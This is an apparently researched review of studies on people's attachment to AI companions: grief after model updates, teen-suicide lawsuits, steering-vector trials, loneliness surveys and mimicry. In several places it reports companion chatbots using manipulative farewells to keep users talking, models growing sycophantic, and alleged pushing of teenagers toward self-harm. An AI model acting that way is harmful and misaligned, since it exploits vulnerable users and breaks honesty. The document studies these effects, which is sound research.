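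Interviews provide the history that transcripts lack. For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, recruited through a Chinese-language online community. They concluded that a companion tends to intensify the emotional state a person is already in, which would explain why some participants felt better for the relationship and others felt worse. This fits the van driver's case, where the same companion might comfort a man who has lost his friends but help another man avoid the friends he has. However, every participant was still in the relationship, so the sample excluded anyone who had become bored or left in distress. Participants may also have misremembered how they felt before the relationship began.

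People who call themselves dependent on chatbots may not mean emotional dependence. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, questioned 290 people in the United States aged 18 to 25 who used general-purpose chatbots at least once a week. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent, but as a group their scores on existing measures did not indicate dependence. On a five-point scale, their median answer was 2 for using chatbots to manage their feelings and 5, the maximum, for using them to make life easier.

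These users worried about handing over too much of their work and losing the ability to do it themselves. Existing scales draw heavily on ideas from addiction and may overlook this worry. The study recruited partly through a newsletter for interns and did not focus on companion users, so it provides little evidence about people in love with Replika. It does show that the survey question "Do you feel dependent on AI?" would put these two very different groups together.

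### Grief when an agent changes

A software update can change how a companion chatbot responds while leaving its name and face the same. Users can experience this as losing the companion, and they may find it harder to say what happened than someone who has lost a friend to death or a quarrel usually does.

In February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority had raised concerns about risks to minors, Replika's owner, Luka, abruptly removed erotic roleplay, including for adult subscribers outside Italy. Some users felt that a partner had rejected them. Pang and colleagues report that moderators of the Replika forum posted suicide hotlines, and that the backlash contributed to Luka restoring the features for existing users.

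A similar reaction followed in August 2025, when OpenAI introduced GPT-5. Many users found it colder than GPT-4o, the model they were used to, and users protested and called for GPT-4o's return. ChatGPT was a general-purpose assistant that OpenAI did not market as a companion, so people can evidently become attached to a chatbot that is not a romantic product.

De Freitas and his colleagues compared the two events using 54,861 Reddit posts. They classified the emotions in posts from the 30 days before and after each change. Boles gives the main results:

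| | Replika, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Erotic roleplay removed without warning | New model, announced in advance |
| Negative posts before | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after | 38% | 33% |
| Mentions of mental health, among posts expressing attachment-related loss | About 20% | About 15% |

Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The increase was larger for Replika, which De Freitas's team considers consistent with the app's focus on intimate relationships. That is plausible, but the changes also differed in that Replika's came without warning and took away something subscribers had paid for, which would annoy even people who felt no bond.

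The timing makes it very likely that the updates caused much of the increase. It is less clear how many individuals became more upset, because an unpopular update can bring new people to a forum to complain. De Freitas acknowledges that Reddit users are probably heavier users than average and that words such as "depressed" in a post are not a clinical assessment. Some protesters may also have missed GPT-4o as a tool rather than as a friend. A novelist, for example, would have had good reason to want it back if carefully tested instructions stopped working.

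These events also cannot show which feature people had become attached to. GPT-5 was reportedly both less warm and less sycophantic, so a user who said that their friend had gone might have missed its warmth or its constant agreement. The Replika update removed sexual content, but it may also have seemed to users that their companion no longer felt the same way about them. An experiment that changed one feature at a time would be more informative, though it is hard to see how researchers could ethically take away someone's companion for a study.

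Researchers disagree about what to call the distress. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* says the grief and anger after Replika's change resembled withdrawal, and suggests that chatbot use can produce patterns similar to behavioural addiction. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, a systematic review, calls it parasocial grief and says the evidence shows associations between the disruption, users' earlier vulnerabilities and their distress, but does not establish causes.

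One way to tell withdrawal from grief would be to offer a replacement. A smoker who runs out of one brand of cigarettes can usually get by with another, but a widow misses a particular person. Withdrawal would be the closer comparison if Replika's users had felt better as soon as they found another app with erotic roleplay, and grief would be if they had wanted only their own companion back. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* makes a related point, that an assistant with the same technical abilities may not feel like the same companion. It proposes studying people who remain unable to adapt to the loss, and presents this inability as a hypothesis rather than a recognised disorder.

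Grief shows that the bond mattered and that separation hurt, which is evidence for one of the four functions of attachment. It does not show whether the user relied on the agent as a safe haven or a secure base. It also does not show that the relationship was unhealthy while it lasted, just as grief for a dog or an old house does not show that the person should never have had it.

The clearest lesson is that the company has power over its users. One of Pang and colleagues' participants, four months into a relationship with an AI partner, feared that a platform rule would leave her "conversing with absence". De Freitas likewise sees the main risk as users becoming vulnerable to an AI company's decisions. Users who are attached to an agent and benefit from it also face this risk, and may have the most to lose.

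### Court cases over the deaths of young users

The most serious claims about emotional dependence come from lawsuits. Sewell Setzer III, from Florida, died by suicide at 14, and his family sued Character.AI in October 2024. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, his mother alleges that he became deeply attached to a character on the platform, experienced it as a romantic partner and withdrew from offline activities before his death. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* mentions a lawsuit against OpenAI over the suicide of another teenager, who had turned to ChatGPT.

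These are allegations and give only one side's account. Pang and colleagues nonetheless call it "proven" that virtual relationships can have severe consequences, citing Setzer's death among their examples. When a teenager dies after months of intense use, the chatbot may have contributed, the teenager may have already been in distress and gone to it for comfort, or both may be true. A court would need evidence about the teenager's life before the chatbot, as well as the conversations, to distinguish between these possibilities.

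Earlier in 2026, Character.AI settled multiple lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Because the cases ended by agreement, no judge or jury has decided whether the chatbot caused a death. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and damaging even if it won.

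In December 2026, The News International reported that Character.ai still faced other private lawsuits, as well as investigations by American states and international regulators (*Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction*, 2026).

Court documents may help researchers because private conversations with chatbots are otherwise hard to obtain. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University project that is using these documents to trace how relationships with agents develop and where they turn dangerous. The documents are less useful for estimating risk because they cover only conversations that ended in alleged harm, not similar ones that ended well.

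Character.AI's future was uncertain in early December 2026. The company had filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October, with debts of more than $50 million according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

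On 2 December, Character.ai named the winners of an auction of its assets in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new firm backed by the New York investment company Octave Advisors, bid more than $32 million in cash and other consideration for the brand, apps and AI models. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The company said the platform would keep operating under its new owner.

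The sale had not yet gone through. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) had listed a court hearing for 3 and 4 December, but *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) gives the dates as 7 and 8 December. Forty-two state attorneys general had moved to block the sale over concerns about children's data. By their count, the company holds sensitive chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, of which 2.1 million belong to minors.

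## Trials and long-term studies of attachment and wellbeing

Forum posts, interviews and court filings show that some people form painful bonds with agents. This evidence cannot establish whether a different design would have prevented the pain, because the users chose their own agents and nobody knows how they would have felt with another. Trials address this problem by randomly assigning people to different versions of an agent and following them for weeks. Results so far suggest that an agent's manner has a modest effect on attachment and very little effect on wellbeing over a month.

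### Turning relationship-seeking up and down

The most detailed trials come from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how relationship-seeking an agent was, meaning how far its behaviour invited a personal bond. A relationship-seeking agent joked, simulated emotion, claimed lived experience, gradually disclosed more about itself and showed interest in the user.

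To control this behaviour they used a steering vector. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in a series of steps called layers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer. If the activations are *h* and the vector is *v*, the next layer works on

*h* + λ*v*

where the multiplier λ (lambda) sets the strength. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At +1 the researchers add one full copy of the vector, which makes the replies friendlier and more personal. At −1 they subtract one copy, and the replies become cold and formal.

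Ogasawara and colleagues found their direction for warmth by averaging a model's activity, but Kirk's team trained theirs. Kirk's team had language models generate about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. They used Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta released in 2024, and kept its weights fixed while adjusting *v* until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely.

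A system prompt would have been simpler, but participants could have undone it by asking the agent to "act more like a tool". When the researchers simulated such requests, models with prompted personas moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the strongly steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point. In a separate study, 297 people found the agent steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

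The vector also raised the model's score on sycophancy tests, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used. People who talked to the friendlier versions were therefore probably talking to more sycophantic ones too. The trials measured the vector's overall effect, so they cannot show how much of it came from simulated feelings, warmth or flattery.

### The two trials

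In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the agent for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The group matched the national census in age, gender and ethnicity. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose products such as ChatGPT.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1). They also randomised the topic (personal and emotional matters, or British policy debates) and whether the agent had notes from earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and, about a month later, answered more questions.

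The main results compare the two positive strengths of relationship-seeking with the two negative ones. The effects are therefore differences between a friendly agent and a deliberately distant one, a bigger contrast than most people would notice between two ordinary chatbots.

### Liking faded while sadness at parting grew

After each conversation, participants rated the agent on scales from 0 to 100. Over the month, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding versions, but no more helpful. The gap in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth, as participants tired a little of the relationship-seeking versions and warmed to the relationship-avoiding ones. This is some of the best evidence for the worry that raters who see a reply only once will overvalue friendliness.

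The results for attachment were different. Each week, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. This sadness, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, was 6.04 points higher with relationship-seeking agents. Participants with these agents also felt better understood (by 10.3 points), relied on the agent somewhat more (2.7) and felt more comfortable confiding in it (2.5).

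Sadness rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and slightly faster with the friendly agents. But most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the agent, so it seems to reflect the coming loss more than a steadily deepening bond. Participants also felt less understood over time in every condition, and this decline was fastest with the friendly agents.

Relationship-seeking agents also raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future by 5.83 points, after adjusting for their initial answers. A single session had no clear effect on this likelihood a month later (1.3 points).

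The researchers also wanted evidence that did not depend on self-reported feelings. At the end of the trial, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let each one either say goodbye to the agent or finish at once. Although saying goodbye took time and earned no extra pay, 44% did so. The odds of saying goodbye were about half as high in a separate trial where people used the agent only once, but participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

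The friendly agents had no overall advantage on this measure, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. Of those who did, 15.8% felt more negative about the agent afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other strengths of relationship-seeking. People may say goodbye out of politeness as much as attachment. The evidence that relationship-seeking increases attachment therefore comes mainly from questionnaires, and the differences are modest. Sadness at parting is also only one of the four functions in the strict definition of attachment.

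### The strongest dose was not the most effective

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at λ = +0.5 and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people may feel at a robot that looks almost human. Alternatively, users may tire of an agent that constantly talks about its feelings. A company that wanted users to become attached would do better with a moderately friendly agent than with a gushing one.

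To see where commercial models fall on this scale, the researchers gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score each reply from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 behaved like their Llama model at about λ = 0.28, roughly halfway between no steering and the strength with the greatest effect.

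The trend is clear for those years, but extending it would be unwise. The prompts came from the set used to test the vector, so they invited the behaviour, and each model answered each prompt only once. According to *Feedback Forensics*, OpenAI's chat models have since become less engaging in some releases and more engaging in others.

### What "one in 23" means

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it. A gambler may enjoy gambling machines less every year but want to play them more. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this pattern by fitting two trend lines to each participant's ratings, one for liking the agent and one for sadness at parting.

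Liking for the agent and sadness at leaving it both rose for 45.2% of participants and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the agent more and were less sad to leave it. For the remaining 23.0%, liking fell while sadness rose, a pattern the researchers call "decoupled dependency". It was more common with relationship-seeking agents. They report a "number needed to harm" of 23, meaning that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking agent instead of a distant one, one more person would show this pattern.

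Suppose that 20.8% of people with distant agents fit the profile, compared with 25.2% of people with friendly ones. These percentages are illustrative and were chosen to fit the published results.

- The difference in risk is 0.252 − 0.208 = 0.044.
- The number needed to harm is 1 ÷ 0.044, or about 23.
- The odds of fitting the profile are 0.252 ÷ 0.748 = 0.337 with a friendly agent and 0.208 ÷ 0.792 = 0.263 with a distant one.
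- The odds ratio is 0.337 ÷ 0.263, or about 1.28, which matches the published figure.

The rate rises from about 21% to 25%. Out of 1,000 people, 252 would fit the profile with a friendly agent and 208 with a distant one. The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. The researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase, and got a *p*-value of 0.025. A two-sided test would have given 0.05, the conventional threshold. The evidence was stronger when they compared friendly agents discussing emotional matters with distant ones discussing policy, where the number needed to harm was 11.

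"Harm" is the standard term from epidemiology, but it suggests more than the researchers measured. Participants fit the profile if their liking fell and their sadness rose, however small the changes. Someone whose liking went from 80 to 77 and whose sadness went from 10 to 14 would qualify. Four weeks of these ratings cannot show the loss of control and lasting harm that clinicians look for in an addiction.

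The friendly agents may also have been more likely to produce the profile simply because they started out more likeable, so their likeability had more room to decline.

### No visible effect on wellbeing

Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before and after the month. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. The estimated effect of relationship-seeking was 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

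Those intervals are narrow enough to make an average effect of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation unlikely in either direction. A null result from a small study would be much less informative. But the trial compared one kind of agent with another and had no randomly assigned group without an agent, so it cannot show that talking to an agent has no effect. An average in the general population could also hide serious harm to a few people.

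Friendly agents made people feel better immediately after a conversation, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit faded over the weeks. Talking about emotional matters increased reliance on the agent by 8.6 points, compared with discussing policy, and left people with slightly worse emotional health at the end (by 0.06 standard deviations).

This result may reflect a small benefit from discussing policy rather than harm. People who discussed policy ended the month in better emotional health than the single-session group, while those who discussed their feelings did not differ from that group. The explanation is tentative because the researchers did not randomise people between the trials.

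Participants' beliefs about AI changed more than their wellbeing did. Relationship-seeking agents moved participants' view of the agent 14.5 points towards "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. They also raised belief that AI really is conscious by 4.9 points, though most participants still thought it was not.

### Voice, text and topic

Another four-week trial gave mostly null results. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, then measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

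None of the assigned conditions significantly affected these outcomes. The paper's first version, from March 2025, reported some advantages for voice that faded with heavy use, so early news coverage may not match the revised paper.

People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes, because the researchers randomised the voice and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk. Losing a job in the second week, for example, might well have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to the chatbot.

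### Five weeks with an assigned agent

For *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people in the summer of 2024 to spend at least ten minutes a day discussing personal and social matters with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi. Another 60 people carried on using the internet and AI as usual.

After five weeks, agreement with the statement "I feel attached to" the agent had risen by 61% in the active group and 28% in the other group, a difference of 33 percentage points (confidence interval 2 to 64). The percentages make the changes sound larger than they are, because moving from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale doubles a person's score. Still, 36 of the 89 agreed at the end that they felt attached, and one wrote of ChatGPT, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night."

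Scores on the dependence questionnaire, which covered symptoms such as withdrawal and loss of control, changed by about the same amount in both groups. At the end, 13 people in the active group and 9 in the other had at least one symptom, about 15% of each group. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate effect, but its results illustrate that attachment can grow without measurable dependence.

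Two features of the study make the attachment result hard to interpret. The researchers suggested several activities, including trying to build a friendship or a deep emotional relationship with the agent, and people who had spent five weeks attempting this may have felt that some attachment was expected of them. The active group also rated the particular agent they had used, while the others rated AI in general, and it is easier to feel attached to ChatGPT than to a category of software.

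### What young adolescents prefer

None of these trials included children. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) asked 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, to read two short conversations. In both, a student complained that classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. The "relational" chatbot said that it cared and was proud of the student. The "transparent" chatbot was kind but more formal, and said that AI does not experience feelings.

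Among those who expressed a view, 67% of the adolescents preferred the relational chatbot and 14% the transparent one, compared with 53% and 29% of the parents. The rest liked both equally. The adolescents also rated the relational chatbot higher than the transparent one on five-point scales of emotional closeness (3.62 vs. 2.83), human-likeness (4.03 vs. 3.30) and trustworthiness (3.95 vs. 3.64).

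The relational chatbot averaged 4.29 for helpfulness and the transparent one 3.88. This gap was wider than the one for trust and only narrowly missed statistical significance, so Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the two seemed similarly helpful is doubtful. Young users might also find a chatbot less useful if a company made it more transparent in this way.

Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had worse family relationships and more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one. This is a reason to pay attention to vulnerable children, but it does not show that the relational style made anyone anxious. The participants read each conversation once and never talked to either chatbot, so the study measured first impressions. The transparent version also combined an honest reminder with stilted phrases such as "Research shows". A warmer chatbot that gave the same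 reminder might have done much better.

### Why the trials seem to disagree

The studies varied different things and measured different outcomes, which accounts for much of the apparent conflict.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Length | Bond with the agent | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Strength of relationship-seeking, topic and memory | Four weeks | More sadness at parting with friendly agents | No difference in emotional or social health between friendly and distant agents |
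| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and type of conversation | Four weeks | No significant effect on emotional dependence | No significant effect on loneliness |
| Chandra and colleagues | Daily emotional use or use as usual | Five weeks | More attachment, no measurable difference in dependence | No significant difference in liking for other people |
| Kim and colleagues | Wording of two conversations | One reading | Relational chatbot seemed closer | Both rated fairly helpful |

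An engaging voice might increase attachment less than an agent that says it has been thinking about the user. Kirk's comparison was also more extreme and had roughly 800 people on each side. The smaller trial divided 981 people among text and two voices, or about 330 for each, so a difference of six points out of 100 would be easier to miss.

The two trials' findings on conversation topic are harder to reconcile. Emotional conversations increased reliance on the agent in Kirk's trial, but personal conversations had no significant effect on dependence in the other trial. The questions participants were asked may explain the difference. Kirk's participants said whether they wished they could consult the agent between sessions and whether they had used its advice. Someone could say yes to both without being dependent, just as people follow a good mechanic's advice.

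On wellbeing, the two four-week trials agree fairly well. Neither found that changing the agent's style made people lonelier or less lonely.

### Relief from loneliness

Experiments over shorter periods, or that compare an agent with some other activity, have often found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises work by De Freitas and his colleagues in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-focused assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief seemed to come from feeling heard, and participants also felt some relief over the course of a week.

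Some longer studies are encouraging too. The same paper describes a six-week study in which students who used a wellness companion improved more in emotional and general wellbeing than students not given the app. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes another in which Replika users and a comparison group started out equally lonely, but the Replika users were less lonely and less socially anxious than the comparison group one, three and five months later.

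*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), by contrast, found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships after 21 days of use. Participants who wanted more social connection tended to anthropomorphise the chatbot more, as Epley's theory predicts, but lonelier participants did not. Those who anthropomorphised it more also reported that it had affected their relationships more. The researchers suggest that attributing human qualities to the chatbot gives it this influence. However, they did not randomise how much participants anthropomorphised it, so people who were more easily affected may simply have been more inclined to do so.

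Texting with a person seems to reduce loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues found this difference when they had people text daily with either a supportive chatbot or a randomly assigned human peer. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* slightly misdescribes the comparison, because the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, which may account for some of their advantage. It is also unclear whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations.

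These results are compatible, because a conversation with an agent can lift a lonely person's mood for the evening and still be a poor substitute for making a friend. If that person would otherwise have watched television alone, it is fairer to compare the conversation with watching television than with making a friend.

### How lonely users can make a harmless companion look harmful

Surveys of ordinary users show less favorable results than most of the experiments. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chats. The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026.

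Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using the site, but 51.0% described their favourite chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". The researchers identified companionship use separately from users' stated reasons, their descriptions and their chats. By each method, it was associated with lower wellbeing among people who used chatbots equally intensively. More intensive use in general was associated with higher wellbeing in two of the three analyses, so the study does not support the view that chatbot use is bad for people regardless of its purpose.

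The link between companionship and lower wellbeing was stronger among people who used chatbots intensively or disclosed a lot to them. This is the study's best-known finding, but it was significant only when companionship was measured by whether people named it as their main reason for using chatbots, which about 130 did. When the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions instead, neither intensity nor disclosure made a significant difference to the link.

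Zhang and colleagues questioned people only once, so they could not have observed anyone starting to feel worse, and they state that they cannot establish causes. Stanford University (2026) nevertheless announced that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse".

Such a link can appear even if companion apps have no effect on loneliness. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 200 are lonely. Half of the lonely people use a companion app, as do a tenth of the others, and the app doesn't change how lonely anyone is. Of the 180 users, 100 are lonely (56%), compared with 100 of the 820 non-users (12%). Users are therefore more than four times as likely to be lonely, entirely because lonely people were more likely to download the app.

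The companion could even be helping. If 25 of the 100 lonely users stopped being lonely because of it, 42% of users would still be lonely, compared with 12% of everyone else. In the real study, people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, which gives some reason to suspect this kind of selection. Its wellbeing score also included loneliness, social support and belonging, and a person with few friends would tend to score poorly on all three before ever opening Character.AI.

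Statistical adjustment helps only if researchers have measured the relevant differences between people. Zhang and colleagues looked at the size of people's social networks and found no sign that using chatbots for companionship made up for having a small one. But two people with the same number of close friends can differ in other relevant ways, such as whether they are going through a divorce.

### Following people for a year

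Repeated surveys can show whether loneliness or the use of AI for companionship changed first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. They surveyed people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

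The results depended on the measure of loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their use of social chatbots were lonelier later. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

Both could be true. Folk and Dunn suggest that loneliness may lead people to chatbots, which may then make it worse. The broader measure is also more stable, so it might not register a small change within a few months. But a single question is a noisy measure of loneliness. The analysis was also exploratory, which gave the researchers more chances of finding a pattern by luck, and they urge caution themselves.

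Even when chatbot use comes before loneliness, it may not be the cause. Suppose a woman's partner moves out in March. She starts talking to a companion chatbot in April and feels loneliest in July, when the lease ends and she has to leave the flat. Her chatbot use came before her worst loneliness but did not cause it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) proposes that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicts lower wellbeing by reducing contact with other people. This is plausible for some users, including anyone who cancels plans to talk to a chatbot, but a breakup could both reduce a person's social life and lead them to start using the app.

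For now, the evidence that companions cause lasting loneliness is weaker than the evidence that they provide brief relief, because the randomised trials lasted only weeks and the year-long study did not assign people to use companions at random. A trial that offered companions to a random half of a group of lonely people and followed everyone for a year would be much more informative than another survey.

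### Farewells that keep users talking

De Freitas's experiments on farewells show why time spent with an agent is a poor sign of attachment, though researchers often treat it as one.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) first examined six companion apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. A GPT model played the user, exchanged a few messages with the companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all, and sorted the manipulative ones into six types.

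Some replies to a user's goodbye implied that leaving would hurt the companion, or hinted that the user was about to miss something. Others pressed the user with questions or ignored the goodbye. Roughly four in ten replies used at least one of these tactics. The simulated users had exchanged only a few messages with each companion, so the tactics were not limited to established relationships.

The team then tested similar replies on about 3,300 American adults. Compared with a neutral farewell, manipulative farewells increased activity after the goodbye, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times. That ratio can look dramatic because most people do almost nothing after saying goodbye. The extra engagement came from curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. Some participants stayed to find out what the companion was hinting at, and others stayed to object.

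Neither reaction is attachment, though both can keep someone in a conversation longer. Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, used sessions of a set length and asked whether people were sad when the conversations ended. An agent could therefore increase either session length or attachment without increasing the other.

Manipulative farewells may weaken the bond. In a final experiment, they made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the companion's message sounded needy or controlling. But participants had only brief conversations with an unfamiliar agent. A user who has confided in a companion for a year might respond to "You're leaving already?" with guilt rather than annoyance.

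## Mimicry of the user's words, feelings and beliefs

Mimicry means reproducing a user's wording, tone, emotions or opinions. Agreeing with users is one form of it, and can keep them coming back to an AI companion without making them feel guilty. One woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) turned to her companion more often because she could count on it to agree with her.

### Four things to mirror

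If a user types "my flatmate ate my birthday cake. AGAIN. i'm so done, she's a selfish pig", an agent could mirror any part of the message.

| What the reply mirrors | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Wording | "You're so done because your flatmate ate your birthday cake again." |
| Style | "wow. AGAIN? when was this" |
| Emotion | "That is outrageous. I'm furious." |
| Opinion | "She is selfish, and you're right to be done with her." |
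| None of these | "It sounds as though you'd already talked to her about this. Did she know the cake was yours?" |

Most real replies combine several kinds of mimicry, but a reply can use one without the others. For example, "hm, did she know it was yours though" copies the user's style but questions their opinion.

Only the last reply in the table shows much understanding. It infers from "AGAIN" that there may have been an earlier conversation, which the user never mentioned, and the user can correct a wrong guess. A program could produce the other replies without understanding what a birthday is. ELIZA was already rewording users' sentences as replies in 1966, and the replies about emotion and opinion require little more than detecting anger and its target.

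Mirroring feels like better evidence than it is because it often is good evidence when it comes from a friend. A friend who repeats the story accurately must have been listening, and one who takes sides has probably thought about it. An agent can do both without effort. The user could test the agent's agreement by starting a new conversation and telling the story from the flatmate's side. If the agent agrees with her too, its agreement isn't evidence of who was in the wrong.

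### Why people like being copied

Psychologists have reported that people like those who copy them. In a 1999 experiment by Tanya Chartrand and John Bargh, an assistant subtly copied some students' posture and mannerisms. These students liked the assistant more than other students did, and thought the conversation had gone more smoothly. Rick van Baaren and colleagues found in 2003 that a waitress received larger tips when she repeated customers' orders word for word, though some customers may just have been glad to know she had the order right.

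In *Digital Chameleons* (2005), Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee tested whether a virtual agent is more persuasive when it mimics its listener. Students in virtual-reality headsets listened to an agent argue for a campus security policy. The agent copied some students' head movements after a four-second delay and replayed an earlier participant's movements to the rest. The students who were mimicked found the agent more persuasive and rated it more favourably, and few noticed the copying.

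Later results are less consistent. In 2016 Joanna Hale and Antonia Hamilton reported two experiments in which virtual characters copied people's head and body movements. People felt more rapport with the mimicking characters in the first experiment. In the second, whose design the researchers had registered in advance, mimicry made no difference to rapport or trust.

Head movements are also very different from opinions, so this work is only a rough guide to chatbots. Text that copies a person too closely may put them off. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, cite a study in which many people found it creepy or invasive when language models were trained on their own social media posts. Subtler mimicry may just make the agent seem more alive. Yun and colleagues list matching a user's slang among the behaviours that lead people to see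 a chatbot as acting with intentions of its own.

### How a language model comes to mirror

Some mirroring happens because a language model predicts each piece of text from everything before it. In its training text, casual messages tended to get casual answers, and people in an argument about a "selfish pig" often kept using the phrase. The user's words therefore make similar words more likely in the reply, which then becomes part of the conversation and affects the next reply. An agent that has called a user's flatmate selfish once is more likely to do so again, even if the user has calmed down.

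Training on approval can strengthen a chatbot's habit of agreeing with users if people prefer replies that agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured that preference in three collections of human choices between replies. In one, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. Ties were the most common result in all three, and much of the preference for agreement occurred where the user was right.

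This is weaker than the usual claim that raters simply reward flattery. But the results varied widely around the average. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while raters in a project designed to capture diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one. How sycophantic a model becomes may therefore depend heavily on whose ratings a developer uses. The researchers did not train a model on these choices, so they could not show how much sycophancy each set of ratings would produce.

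Researchers trained a small Llama model using another language model as the judge. They asked a model to write marking instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning agreement. The instructions for supportiveness still penalised replies that "challenge the user's position". After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% for models trained to show the opposite. The researchers had deliberately picked 20 values that seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement. Among values picked at random, some increased it and others reduced it.

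Stored profiles can also carry a user's opinions into later conversations. After the conversation about the cake, the agent might save the note "has a selfish flatmate", and the model could receive it weeks later. The model would then continue from the user's angry opinion as it would from any other background fact.

Finally, a company can tell the model to match the user's tone, as xAI did with its chatbot Grok. This instruction takes one line in a system prompt, and it would make an agent return a user's abuse as well as their gentleness.

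### Emotional mirroring in companion chats

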